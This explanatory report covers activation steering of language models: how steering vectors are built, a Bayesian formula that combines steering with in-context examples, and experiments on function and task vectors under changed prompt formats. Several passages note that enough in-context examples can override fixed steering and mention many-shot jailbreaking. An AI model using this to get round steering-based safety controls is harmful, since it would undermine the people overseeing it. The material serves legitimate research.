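# How the Language of a Prompt and the Number of In-Context Examples Affect the Steering of Language Models

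## How steering works and how a changed prompt can upset it

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing the numbers that the model computes while it runs. Usually, the software adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, at one point in the computation. Someone who wants a chatbot to flatter its users less, or to refuse dangerous requests more often, can build such a vector from a few hundred short texts and switch it on or off. Older methods rewrite the prompt or fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that its weights (the stored numbers that define it) change. Steering leaves the weights unchanged. According to Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, its main attractions are that it needs little data and takes little computation to run.

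An experimenter has to build and adjust the vector on a particular kind of prompt, often a short multiple-choice question in English. But a user may write in Arabic, or paste in fifty solved problems before asking a new one. The same vector is then added to different numbers inside the model, so the result may differ too.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of similar processing stages called layers. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer adds a correction to that list. The running total is called the residual stream. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of articles on the internals of transformers, describes each layer as having two parts. An attention part brings in information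 from other tokens, and a small neural network then transforms the result. Both parts take their input from the stream and add their output back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for a token at a given layer. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model on which researchers tested many of the early steering methods, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

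Because layers add to the stream, a vector inserted at layer 13 continues to layer 14 and beyond, mixed with what later layers add, so a single addition can influence the whole answer. Through attention, the activation at the end of a prompt also depends on everything before it, including the language, the layout and any solved examples. The same question therefore produces a different activation when it is written in Chinese or comes after twenty others.

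### How to build a steering vector

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard steering method, contrastive activation addition (CAA). CAA uses pairs of texts, called contrast pairs, in which one text shows a behaviour and the other does not. Both texts contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. One question, for example, is whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. The text ending in the letter for "yes" shows corrigibility (acceptance of correction and modification), and the text ending in the letter for "no" shows the opposite.

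The experimenter runs the model on both texts, records the activation at the answer letter in some chosen layer, and subtracts one from the other. The steering vector v is the average of these differences over all N pairs:

v = (1/N) × Σ [ a(question, answer with the behaviour) − a(question, answer without it) ]

Here a(…) is the activation. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so v is also the mean activation of the texts that show the behaviour minus the mean activation of those that do not, which explains the name "difference in means". Since the question is the same on both sides, most of what its topic contributes to the activation cancels, leaving whatever the answers on one side have in common. Ideally this is only the behaviour, but if the answer showing the behaviour were always labelled A, the vector would also encode the letter.

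To steer, the software replaces each activation h at the chosen layer by

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A positive strength should make the behaviour more likely and a negative one less likely; at zero the model runs as usual. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt, so that the push acts on the whole answer and leaves the processing of the prompt itself alone.

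The formula does not specify the layer or the strength. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with strengths of −1 and 1, then tested a range of strengths at the layer with the largest effect. They kept these strengths moderate because strong steering degrades the text. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) aims to shorten this kind of search using the geometry of the activations.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, inference-time intervention (ITI), that can instead take its steering direction from a trained classifier. This simple program learns to separate the activations of true answers from those of false ones, and the steering direction is perpendicular to the boundary it learns. Li and colleagues also use such classifiers to choose which attention heads (the separate units within an attention part) to steer. For most of their experiments,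 though, they use a difference in means as the direction.

Both methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept such as truthfulness or refusal as a direction in the space of activations, so that moving along the direction strengthens the concept. Braun sets out evidence for and against it. For steering to work when the prompt changes, the direction must also be roughly the same on the new prompts as on the old ones.

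### Changed prompts, and two meanings of "few-shot"

A distribution shift is a difference between the prompts used to build and tune a steering vector and the prompts it is later used on. In a language shift, the prompt is in another language but has the same meaning. An in-context example, or shot, is a worked question and answer placed before the real question in the prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses "many-shot" prompts, which contain dozens or hundreds of these examples.

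A good translation is meant to keep the content of a prompt the same, but in-context examples add content, and their effect depends heavily on what they show. Twenty answers in which an assistant flatters the user work in the same direction as a vector for flattery, while twenty blunt answers work against it. Twenty solved arithmetic problems have no obvious bearing on flattery, though they do make the prompt longer and change its format.

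Whether a shift does harm also depends on what the experimenter may adjust afterwards. A fixed operating point is a layer and steering strength chosen once and not retuned for new kinds of prompt. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) requires one because people who deploy a steered model are unlikely to recalibrate it for every new situation. This seems to describe deployment accurately, but a failure at a fixed operating point doesn't show whether another strength would have worked.

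Researchers use "few-shot" in two senses, which causes confusion. In the older sense, it means a few in-context examples. A prompt might contain three film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth for the model to label. In the other sense, it means building the steering vector from only a few contrast pairs, such as 25 of an available 500. This report calls that few-sample extraction, and it is what Ding and colleagues mean by "few-shot".

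Extracting a steering vector from few samples can leave the user's prompt unchanged, but it makes the vector a noisier estimate because the average depends more on which pairs the experimenter happened to draw. If the pairs are drawn independently, the sampling error of the average shrinks with the square root of their number, so going from 500 pairs to 25 multiplies the error by about 4.5. In-context examples in the user's prompt instead change the activations to which the vector is added, even if the vector itself is precise.

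In-context examples can also appear in the extraction prompts, the texts from which the experimenter builds the steering vector. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) include five examples in some extraction prompts and leave the test prompts unchanged. An experimenter can vary the number of examples in each extraction prompt without changing the number of contrast pairs.

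### Three ways a shift can spoil a fixed vector

Suppose a single number, the behaviour score, measures how strongly an activation h expresses the behaviour. The simplest such score is w·h: multiply each number in h by the matching number in a list w, and add up the products. The list w is the direction that carries the behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues use a score of this kind, with a constant added, in their probability model of steering. After steering, the score is

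w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

The term w·h is the unsteered model's score, and α(w·v) is the amount that steering adds to it. A changed prompt can alter either term, as well as things the score doesn't include.

In this made-up example, activations have two numbers instead of thousands. w is (1, 0), so only the first number counts towards the behaviour. The vector v is also (1, 0) and the strength is 2, so the push adds 2 to the score. A score above zero means the behaviour is more likely than not.

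A changed prompt can make steering fail by lowering the score the model starts from. Suppose the unsteered model scores −1 on the original prompts and steering raises this to +1. If it scores −3 on the new prompts, the same push raises it only to −1, and the behaviour still fails to appear. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, regard this as a major limitation of CAA, which adds the same amount however much of the behaviour is already present. For example, the model refuses a request for help with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) before any steering and does not refuse a request for career advice, but CAA adds the same amount to both. Their alternative removes whatever the activation contains along the steering direction and puts in a chosen amount, which would take both −1 and −3 to the same final score.

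**A different direction.** Now suppose that on the new prompts the behaviour depends on w = (0.5, 0.87), a direction of about the same length but 60 degrees away from the old one. The vector is still (1, 0), so steering at strength 2 moves the activation by only 2 × 0.5 = 1 along w. A prompt that starts at −1 along w therefore reaches only 0. Steering also moves the activation by about 1.73 at right angles to w, which can affect whatever else the model represents there. Doubling the strength would restore the full effect, but it would also double this sideways movement.

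**A changed prompt can make steering do more damage to the answer.** A side effect is an unintended change caused by steering, such as less fluent or less relevant text. Suppose that ordinary text keeps the first number between −4 and 4, and that the later layers work properly only within that range. A push of 2 from −1 gives 1, which is well inside the range. But a prompt full of examples of the behaviour may already put the number at 3, and the same push then takes it to 5. The answer may now be gibberish even though its behaviour score is excellent. Bigelow and colleagues similarly note that steering with unlimited strength moves the activation out of the region where their score is meaningful. The margin for error might be smaller in a language in which the model is already less fluent, but this is a conjecture that experiments would need to test.

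These failures can occur together. A prompt that starts at −3 along the turned direction ends at −2, and a reader cannot tell from the final score alone how much of the shortfall comes from the start and how much from the push. The remedies differ. A lower start needs a stronger push, provided the text stays coherent, while a different direction needs a new vector. If the answer is already becoming incoherent, a stronger push would make it worse.

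The illustration also simplifies by treating the score as a linear function of the activation. In a real model, the layers between the point of steering and the final answer are not linear, so a push of the same size at layer 13 can change the output by different amounts.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can use a theory of how the starting point set by the prompt combines with the push from steering to build a mathematical model that predicts how steering will work on untested prompts. The model may fail for behaviours other than those it was fitted to.

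Controlled experiments keep the vector, layer and strength fixed and change one feature of the prompt, such as its language. They are the most direct way to find out whether that feature matters. Explaining why it matters also requires the unsteered baseline, which is the same model's score on the same prompts without steering. In the illustration, the gain over the baseline stays at 2 when the starting score is lower, but falls to 1 when the direction has turned. Experimenters often report probabilities, which flatten out near 0 and 100 per cent, so equal gains in the underlying score can appear as unequal gains in probability.

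Benchmarks test several methods and models in the same way, which gives a better idea of how common a failure is, but they can miss failures they don't measure. For example, steering can raise the probability of the letter A as intended while making the model's free text worse, and only a test of that text, or of unrelated abilities, will detect the damage.

Internal measurements compare activations. An experimenter can build one vector from English prompts and another from Chinese ones, then compute the angle between them. This comes closest to testing whether the direction has changed, but vectors that point in different directions can have the same effect on the behaviour score. With w = (1, 0), the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, yet at strength 2 each adds 2 to the score.

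## A probability model of in-context examples and steering

Bigelow and colleagues propose a formula for the combined effect of in-context examples and a steering vector on a model. Their Bayesian account describes the model as if it started with a prior (a probability given to a hypothesis before any evidence) and revised it as evidence came in. The hypothesis here is that the prompt calls for a certain behaviour, such as answering like a narcissist. In-context examples add evidence for the hypothesis, and steering shifts the prior. Bigelow and colleagues call the resulting probability the model's "belief", and they measure it as the probability that the model gives the answer that fits the behaviour.

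### Deriving the formula

The derivation works with odds. If a behaviour has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of four to one. The log odds are the natural logarithm of this number. They are zero when p is 0.5 and positive when the behaviour is more likely than not. To turn log odds back into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−log odds))

Bigelow and colleagues switch between two sign conventions in their equations. Read in the usual way, one equation implies that examples of a behaviour make that behaviour less likely, which is the opposite of the intended meaning. The version above avoids this problem.

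In log odds, Bayes' rule becomes an addition. Write c for the behaviour, c′ for its absence and x for the examples in the prompt:

log [P(c|x) / P(c′|x)] = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + log [P(x|c) / P(x|c′)]

The first term on the right is the prior. The second measures how much better the examples fit the behaviour than its absence.

Bigelow and colleagues first suppose that each example counts by a fixed amount against whichever hypothesis it contradicts. Every example in their prompts shows the behaviour, so N examples would supply N equal amounts of evidence. Real models gain less from each further example, however. Earlier measurements suggest that the contribution of the nth example falls roughly as A/n^α, where A and α are constants and α lies between 0 and 1. Adding up the contributions gives approximately

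A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ [A/(1 − α)] × N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

This α is an exponent, not the steering strength, which the previous section called α and Bigelow and colleagues call m. If the exponent α is 0.5, evidence grows with the square root of N, so four times as many examples give only twice as much evidence. Bigelow and colleagues included this slowdown because models behave that way, not because Bayes' rule requires it.

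If the log odds behave like the linear score of the previous section, steering adds m(w·v) to them, and w·v is a constant, a. With b for the log odds of the unsteered model before any examples, the whole formula is

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Steering "changes the prior" only in the sense that a·m doesn't depend on the examples, so it can be merged with b. The name is partly a labeling choice, because any constant shift in the log odds would fit it equally well. The testable part of the formula is the addition, which implies that steering at a given strength moves the log odds by the same amount after a hundred examples as after none.

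The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass zero. Setting them to zero and solving for N gives the crossover, the number of examples at which this happens:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

If a·m + b is already positive, there is no crossover to find, because the model favours the behaviour without any examples.

### A worked example

With the invented values a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log odds are 2m − 4 + √N. Without steering (m = 0), they start at −4, a probability of about 0.02, and reach zero when √N is 4, so N* is 16. Steering towards the behaviour at m = +1 raises the starting log odds to −2 and lowers N* to 4, while steering against it at m = −1 lowers the starting log odds to −6 and raises N* to 36.

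| Examples (N) | Log odds, unsteered | Log odds at m = −1 | Probability, unsteered | Probability at m = −1 | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −6 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −2 | −4 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 36 | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 64 | 4 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

Steering against the behaviour lowers its log odds by 2 in every row, but the drop in probability ranges from 0.02 to 0.38. An experimenter who looked only at probabilities might wrongly conclude that the vector hardly works on a bare question, works very well after 16 examples, and has lost about three quarters of its effect by 64. The drop is small on the bare question because the behaviour is already rare there, but the vector still makes it about seven times rarer.

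The crossover also moves unevenly. At strengths of 0, −1, −2 and −3 it lies at 16, 36, 64 and 100 examples, so each further unit of steering takes more examples to offset than the last. But if the formula holds for prompts of any length, enough examples will outweigh any fixed strength. Researchers who study many-shot jailbreaking have similarly found that a long run of examples can bring out behaviour that training had suppressed. Bigelow and colleagues reproduce the typical curve, in which the behaviour changes slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. Near the crossover, a modest change in the prompt has a large effect on the probability. In the invented case, going from 9 examples to 25 raises the unsteered probability from 0.27 to 0.73.

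### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of a thousand questions each. The sets cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asks whether the model would make a given statement. "Yes" fits the persona in half of the questions and "no" in the other half, so a vector can't succeed merely by making "yes" more likely. They built the vectors with CAA and added them at the layer where steering worked best, which was layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, their main model.

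For each persona, they combined 29 steering strengths with 25 example counts from 0 to 128. At each combination, they averaged the model's probability of the answer that fits the persona over 100 randomly drawn prompts. They then estimated the four constants a, b, γ and α from the resulting 725 averages. To check the fit, they repeatedly left out two or three neighbouring strengths and predicted the results at those strengths from the rest. The correlation between predicted and observed probabilities averaged 0.98 over the five personas, and the correlation for the crossovers was 0.97.

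These are very good results for a formula with four constants, but many of the 725 averages sit close to 0 or 1, and any curve that rises in about the right place will correlate highly with them. The crossovers are a harder test because they depend on exactly where the rise happens. Bigelow and colleagues held out only steering strengths and fitted the constants afresh for every persona and model, so the constants can't be used to predict how an untried behaviour or a new vector would respond. The fit does support adding the effects of steering and examples, since the same few constants describe both long and short prompts without a term for an interaction between the two.

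The result carries over to other models. The correlation was 0.98 over the whole grid and 0.91 for crossovers in Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 for both in Gemma-2-9B. In the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, a few examples were often enough to bring out the persona, and the correlation was 0.98. It fell to 0.87 for traits that the model already tends to show, such as an interest in science. The formula may fit these traits less well, or the probabilities may cover a smaller range, which tends to lower a correlation.

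Another task, unrelated to personality, has the model label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative. The examples in the prompt swap the labels, so the model has to learn the new labelling from them. Bigelow and colleagues built a vector from the difference between the swapped and the normal labelling. The formula's predictions of how often the model would use the swapped labels had a correlation of 0.96 with how often it did. The model needed many more examples for this task than for the personas. Although the task has three labels, the formula still treats it as a choice between two hypotheses, swapped or normal labelling.

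### Where the fit stops

The steering term is linear only within a range of strengths. For the three "dark" personas in Llama-3.1-8B, the log odds rose linearly with steering strength between about −3 and 3, and for the two kinds of nihilism only between −1.5 and 1.5. At much larger strengths, the probability of the answer that fits the behaviour drifted towards 0.5, and even a prompt with many examples didn't reverse this. This conflicts with the formula, under which a large positive m should make the behaviour nearly certain.

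*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model mathematically and compares its predictions with eleven language models. As the strength grows, the total probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve, in agreement with Bigelow and colleagues. The probabilities of most individual words, however, rise to a peak and then fall, until only a few words are left. The strength at which they peak depends on the prompt, so a strength that suits one context can be too high for another. The simplified model assumes that every concept is a separate set of words, which is unrealistic for a concept like narcissism, but the warning about fixed strengths doesn't seem to depend on that assumption. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) borrows the additive formula and likewise restricts it to a "local regime" in which the interventions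 have predictable effects.

In at least one model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at any strength that Bigelow and colleagues report. They suggest that the model may represent the behaviours non-linearly, that CAA may have produced a poor vector, or that the model may not represent the behaviours at all. The formula cannot distinguish these explanations, since each would give a value of *a* close to zero. They built vectors only with CAA, so it is also unclear how much of the regularity is specific to CAA and how much applies to steering in general.

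The examples are also unusually uniform, all showing the same behaviour in the same format, which is why a single count, N, can represent the evidence. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested prompts with up to 16 examples and found that for broad targets the first few brought most of the gain. For finely specified targets, further examples helped less and sometimes did harm, whereas γN^(1−α) can only increase with N. Ordinary text differs even more from this setting. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a model after each sentence of a story how happy or sad the story was. The hero drops into a hole, finds frightened creatures there, and eventually rescues them. The ratings rose and fell with these events, which a count of sentences would not predict.

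Steering a quantity also raises a difficulty that steering a yes-or-no behaviour does not, because a quantity has intermediate values that the model can get wrong. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model long lists of numbers scattered around an average, and found that the activations for different averages lie along a curve. They then steered in a straight line from an average of 300 towards one of 700. Halfway along, the model's predictions centred on 500 but were spread much too widely, because the straight line had left the curve.

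The shared formula also does not show that examples and steering work in the same way inside the model. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* using function vectors, which come from the activations of prompts with in-context examples. In the two cases they selected, an effective push was 77 times (in Qwen) and 26 times (in Llama) as large as the typical change in activation that correct examples cause at the same layer. A push the size of that typical change did very little. Two interventions can therefore have the same effect on the log odds while changing the activations in quite different ways.

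Perhaps the most important limit is that the formula describes averages, while someone who deploys a steered model has to worry about individual prompts. Each of the 725 numbers is an average over a hundred prompts, and it can shift steadily even if some prompts shift a lot and others don't shift at all or shift in the opposite direction.

### Whether the direction changes as the context grows

If a long prompt changed the direction that carries the behaviour, the constant a would depend on the prompt and the addition would fail.

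An exploratory experiment by Bigelow and colleagues hints at such a change. They built several vectors for psychopathy in Llama-3.1-8B, placing a different number of examples before the question in each set of extraction prompts. Adding a single example made the vector much longer and abruptly changed its direction. After they rescaled all the vectors to the same length, those built with examples steered more weakly than the one built from questions alone, though the effect recovered a little as the number of examples rose. They have no explanation for this result, which contradicts the natural expectation that examples would make the behaviour clearer and improve the vector. The vector built from questions alone still worked in prompts with many examples, so a change in the measured direction does not necessarily weaken the original vector.

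A conversation can even reverse how a model represents true and false answers on a topic. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used simple yes-or-no questions to train a classifier that separates true from false answers in the activations of Gemma 3 27B, and took its direction as a measure of "factuality". They then replayed a prewritten conversation in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Afterwards, on questions about chakras, the false answers lay further towards the factual end than the true ones, and the model's accuracy fell from 78 per cent to zero. On general science questions, the true answers still lay further towards the factual end, and the model still answered 95 per cent correctly.

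This reversal doesn't by itself contradict the formula. A conversation may move particular answers along a fixed direction, much as in-context examples do, which would change only the starting score. A steering test by Lampinen and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a constant a. They used a second direction, measured just before the answer. Steering along it made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" in an empty context but "no" after the chakra conversation, which means that a in the formula had changed sign.

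Steering kept its usual effect after another long conversation, about whether the model is conscious, so length alone is not enough to reverse a vector's effect. Other results from Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the role the model plays matters more. The factuality measure swung back and forth when the model argued both sides of a debate, and it moved much less after stories that were plainly fiction. They tried only a few conversations and don't know the mechanism, so we can't say how common such reversals are.

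A change of role doesn't always change the effect of steering. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) applied a vector for the preferences of a model's default assistant persona while the model played six different personas. Going from negative to positive steering raised the probability of choosing the favoured task from about 0.05 to about 0.95 on average, and by at least 0.81 for every persona. In open-ended writing, the same vector seemed to strengthen whichever persona was active, making an evil character more evil. A vector's effect can therefore depend on context in free text even when it is steady in forced choices, and the formula has only been tested on forced choices.

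The effect of steering can also reverse from one question to the next, even without a long context. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, built a vector meant to favour correct answers and tested it in a small Gemma model on questions about social bias and safety. Steering favoured whichever answer the model already gave the higher probability, whether it was right or wrong. The vector had apparently captured something like "the model's more probable answer", which is the correct answer only on questions the model already gets right.

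The persona vectors of Bigelow and colleagues don't seem to work like this. The vectors were built from questions on which the persona's answer was unlikely. If they had represented "unlikely answer", they would have begun to work against the persona once enough examples had made its answer likely, but the curves show no such reversal at the crossover. Even so, an experimenter who relies on a constant a should check that the vector still pushes in the intended direction on prompts where the model's preference has changed. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) adds that the effect of a fixed direction differs between positions in the text, and that at some positions it suppresses the concept it should promote.

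The most direct test of the addition uses coin tosses. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models a record of tosses, steered their prediction for the next toss, and then added new tosses to the prompt. Their steering vector was the difference in mean activation between records with 75 per cent heads and records with 25 per cent. When they applied it at every position in Llama-3.1-8B, it shifted the log odds by an amount that stayed constant as new tosses were added, as the formula requires. In Qwen3.8-27B the shift grew with the number of new tosses. In Qwen3-8B the vector did not change the first prediction but made the model almost unresponsive to new tosses. The slope of its prediction on the share of heads in sixteen new tosses fell from 0.67 to 0.10, so steering acted mainly on γ in that model. The result that fits the formula comes from the same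 model that produced most of Bigelow and colleagues' data, and it may not be typical.

When the vector is applied also matters. In a second setup, Li and colleagues added it only once, at the last few positions of the original record. The prediction shifted as intended, but after sixteen new tosses at most 12 per cent of the shift remained in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 24 per cent in Qwen3-8B. When a genuine record produced the same initial shift, over 40 per cent remained. A neutral passage of equal length didn't remove the steered shift, so the loss came from the new evidence rather than the added distance. Qwen3.8-27B, which is built differently, kept at least as much of the steered shift as of one produced by a genuine record. The additive formula therefore suits a vector that stays on while the model processes the examples. If the software steers briefly and the user then supplies more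 examples, a·m can shrink towards zero.

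## Experiments with vectors taken from in-context examples

In the formula above, in-context examples and a steering vector contribute separately to the same log odds. In an older line of research, experimenters test whether a vector can replace the examples. They run the model on a prompt with several solved examples, save some of the numbers it computes, and insert them while the model processes a question without the examples. If the model then answers as if it had seen the examples, the saved numbers must have encoded the task.

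Most of the tasks are simple, such as giving the opposite of a word or the capital of a country. A prompt containing only the word "salty" doesn't indicate that the expected answer is "sweet", so a model's accuracy without examples is usually near zero. This makes the effect of a vector easy to see.

### How to turn examples into a vector

In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (October 2023) start from a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →". The task vector is the activation at the last arrow in a middle layer, when the model has processed the examples and is about to name a colour. They then give the model only "Corn →" and replace the arrow's activation in the same layer with the saved one. Later layers can still access the word "Corn" through attention, so the model should output "Yellow". The first prompt ends with "Plum" instead of "Corn"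 to keep the answer to the real question out of the saved activation. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this method kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy achieved with examples, while prompts without examples reached only 10 to 20 per cent. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked instead for the attention heads that carry the task. They first average each head's output at the last token over many prompts that show the task. Next they shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows any task, and replace one head's output with its saved average. If the correct answer becomes much more likely, that head matters. They rank the heads by this effect, averaged over many tasks, and add up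 the average outputs of the best ones:

function vector = Σ (average output of head j on prompts that show the task), over the selected heads j

In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, the vector is built from 10 of the 448 heads and added to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the layers. On six tasks, this raised GPT-J's accuracy on questions without examples from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent, and that of the much larger Llama 2 70B from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. These figures cover only questions that the model gets right with ten examples, so they measure how much of the examples' effect the vector can reproduce. Adding the average activation of a whole layer brought GPT-J to only 9.5 per cent. Hendel and colleagues got much better results with whole activations, but they replaced the old activation instead of adding to it.

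Liu and colleagues introduced in-context vectors, also in 2023. These are closer than function vectors to the steering vectors of the earlier sections, because they come from contrast pairs. The vector is the main direction in which the activations of the paired texts differ, rather than their average difference. Liu and colleagues add it at every layer and every token, whereas a function vector goes into one layer.

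### When the format of the prompt changes

Todd and colleagues were optimistic that function vectors would work in new kinds of prompt. With 20 other layouts for the questions and answers, GPT-J averaged 40 per cent accuracy on bare questions with the vector, against 6 per cent without it. They also put words into ordinary sentences, such as one beginning "When I think of the word" and ending "it usually means". With the vector for opposites, GPT-J produced the right word in 46 to 68 per cent of cases, depending on the sentence, whereas it almost never did so without the vector.

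*Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) tests function vectors and in-context vectors on the same six tasks, using Llama 2-Chat 7B. Four tasks have an exact answer: giving opposites, giving synonyms, naming capital cities and capitalising a word. The other two require a change of behaviour, either cleaning up a toxic sentence or following a negative review with something positive.

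The experiments on the exact tasks used three kinds of prompt: a bare question in the layout of the extraction prompts, a question preceded by three examples with shuffled answers, and a question within an ordinary sentence. Both kinds of vector worked reasonably well when the layout resembled that of the extraction prompts, and both generally lost accuracy in ordinary sentences. Function vectors stayed well above the unsteered baseline on all four tasks, while in-context vectors lost nearly all their effect on some tasks and kept it on others. Function vectors were more accurate than in-context vectors on every exact task in every setting.

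Brumley and colleagues tested the behavioural tasks only on bare questions, so we don't know how much less effective either vector becomes on these tasks when the format changes. This gap matters because people want steering much more for tasks like cleaning up toxic text than for naming capitals. On the bare questions, in-context vectors did better. In one version of the experiment, they raised the share of positive continuations from 24 to 87 per cent, while the function vector lowered it to 15. But the text became much more repetitive, and the score excluded the most repetitive answers. Another layout for the contrast pairs made the text more fluent but the steering somewhat weaker.

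The layout of the contrast pairs also affected accuracy on capitalisation. With one layout, the in-context vector gave 26 per cent accuracy, slightly below the 29 per cent without steering. With a layout closer to the test questions, the in-context vector gave 67 per cent and the function vector 97 per cent. Brumley and colleagues conclude that in-context vectors overfit to the style of the texts they come from.

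The comparison favours in-context vectors, since Brumley and colleagues tuned their strength and number of pairs for each task but left function vectors at their default layer and strength. Function vectors led on exact tasks despite this disadvantage, which makes that result more convincing, but their failure on behavioural tasks is weaker evidence against them. Adding function vectors at two middle layers instead improved performance on the behavioural tasks by up to 21 per cent.

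A bigger change of format can alter the vector's direction. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations between words, such as opposites. For each relation, they built separate function vectors from open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. Vectors for the same relation but from different formats were nearly at right angles. Todd and colleagues had mostly varied the punctuation and labels around open questions, which may be why they found that format mattered much less.

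To test how this affects steering, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three pairs of opposites, then two English words with their French translations, and then a new word. When the new word was "salty", unsteered Llama 3.1 70B gave the French translation a probability of 49 per cent and "sweet" 2 per cent. The function vectors for opposites carried the format of the prompts they were extracted from as well as the task. The vector from open English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French questions mostly raised the beginnings of French words for "sweet". The one from multiple-choice questions raised an opening bracket by 53 points, because answers in its extraction prompts begin with one.

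Opiełka and colleagues also built "concept vectors" from the heads whose outputs for the same relation are most alike across formats. These raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from. Averaged over many prompts, they gave smaller gains than function vectors when the formats matched but steadier gains when the formats differed. They did almost nothing on bare questions. The researchers think that concept vectors can only amplify a task that the prompt already shows. If so, the vectors' effect depends on the examples, which the additive formula does not allow. But the experiments measured changes in probability, and when an answer starts out very unlikely, its log odds can rise with little change in its probability.

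*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) built function vectors for the same tasks from written instructions and from examples. It found that the two kinds of vector differ and rely on only partly overlapping parts of the model.

### How often a vector can stand in for the examples

The early results came from a few models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Their 11 tasks cover opposites, past tenses, capital cities, and translation between English and four other languages. For each model and task, they divided the steered model's accuracy on questions without examples by the unsteered model's accuracy with five examples.

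| Share of model-task combinations that reach | 50% of five-example accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures favour the vectors. Each uses the best layer for that model and task, and the search also picks the best strength and number of heads. The ratio doesn't subtract the model's score with neither vector nor examples, so it includes whatever part of the task the model could already do. Even so, a function vector with default settings reached at least 90 per cent of the examples' accuracy in only a fifth of the combinations.

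Da Silva and colleagues found no simple rule for which models and tasks the vectors work on. Translation out of English was hard for function vectors in many models and needed more attention heads than translation into English. For capital cities, two heads were nearly enough in GPT-J. In Mistral 7B, the vector had no effect until it used 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, helped function vectors on average and hurt task vectors. The best steering strength also varied, and adjusting it recovered lost accuracy in many models, whereas Brumley and colleagues had got incoherent text when they varied it. Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural feature that explained the differences between models.

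*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In six models, function vectors worked best on tasks the model could already do fairly well without examples (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87). A vector for naming the category a word belongs to gave 90 per cent accuracy in one Gemma model and under 9 per cent in a Llama model. This suggests that the vectors activate abilities a model already has. Part of the correlation would arise anyway, though, because a model that is more accurate before steering will usually also be more accurate after it.

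Newer models still show a large gap. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared all three kinds of vector against eight examples in the prompt and against its own method, the task operator. The table gives some of the accuracies for Qwen3-8B, in per cent.

| Task | Bare question | In-context vector | Function vector | Task vector | Task operator | Eight examples |
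|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a word into French | 0 | 0 | 37 | 49 | 67 | 69 |
| Reversing a list of letters | 0 | 0 | 21 | 9 | 60 | 67 |
| School arithmetic problems | 59 | 60 | 64 | 74 | 79 | 91 |

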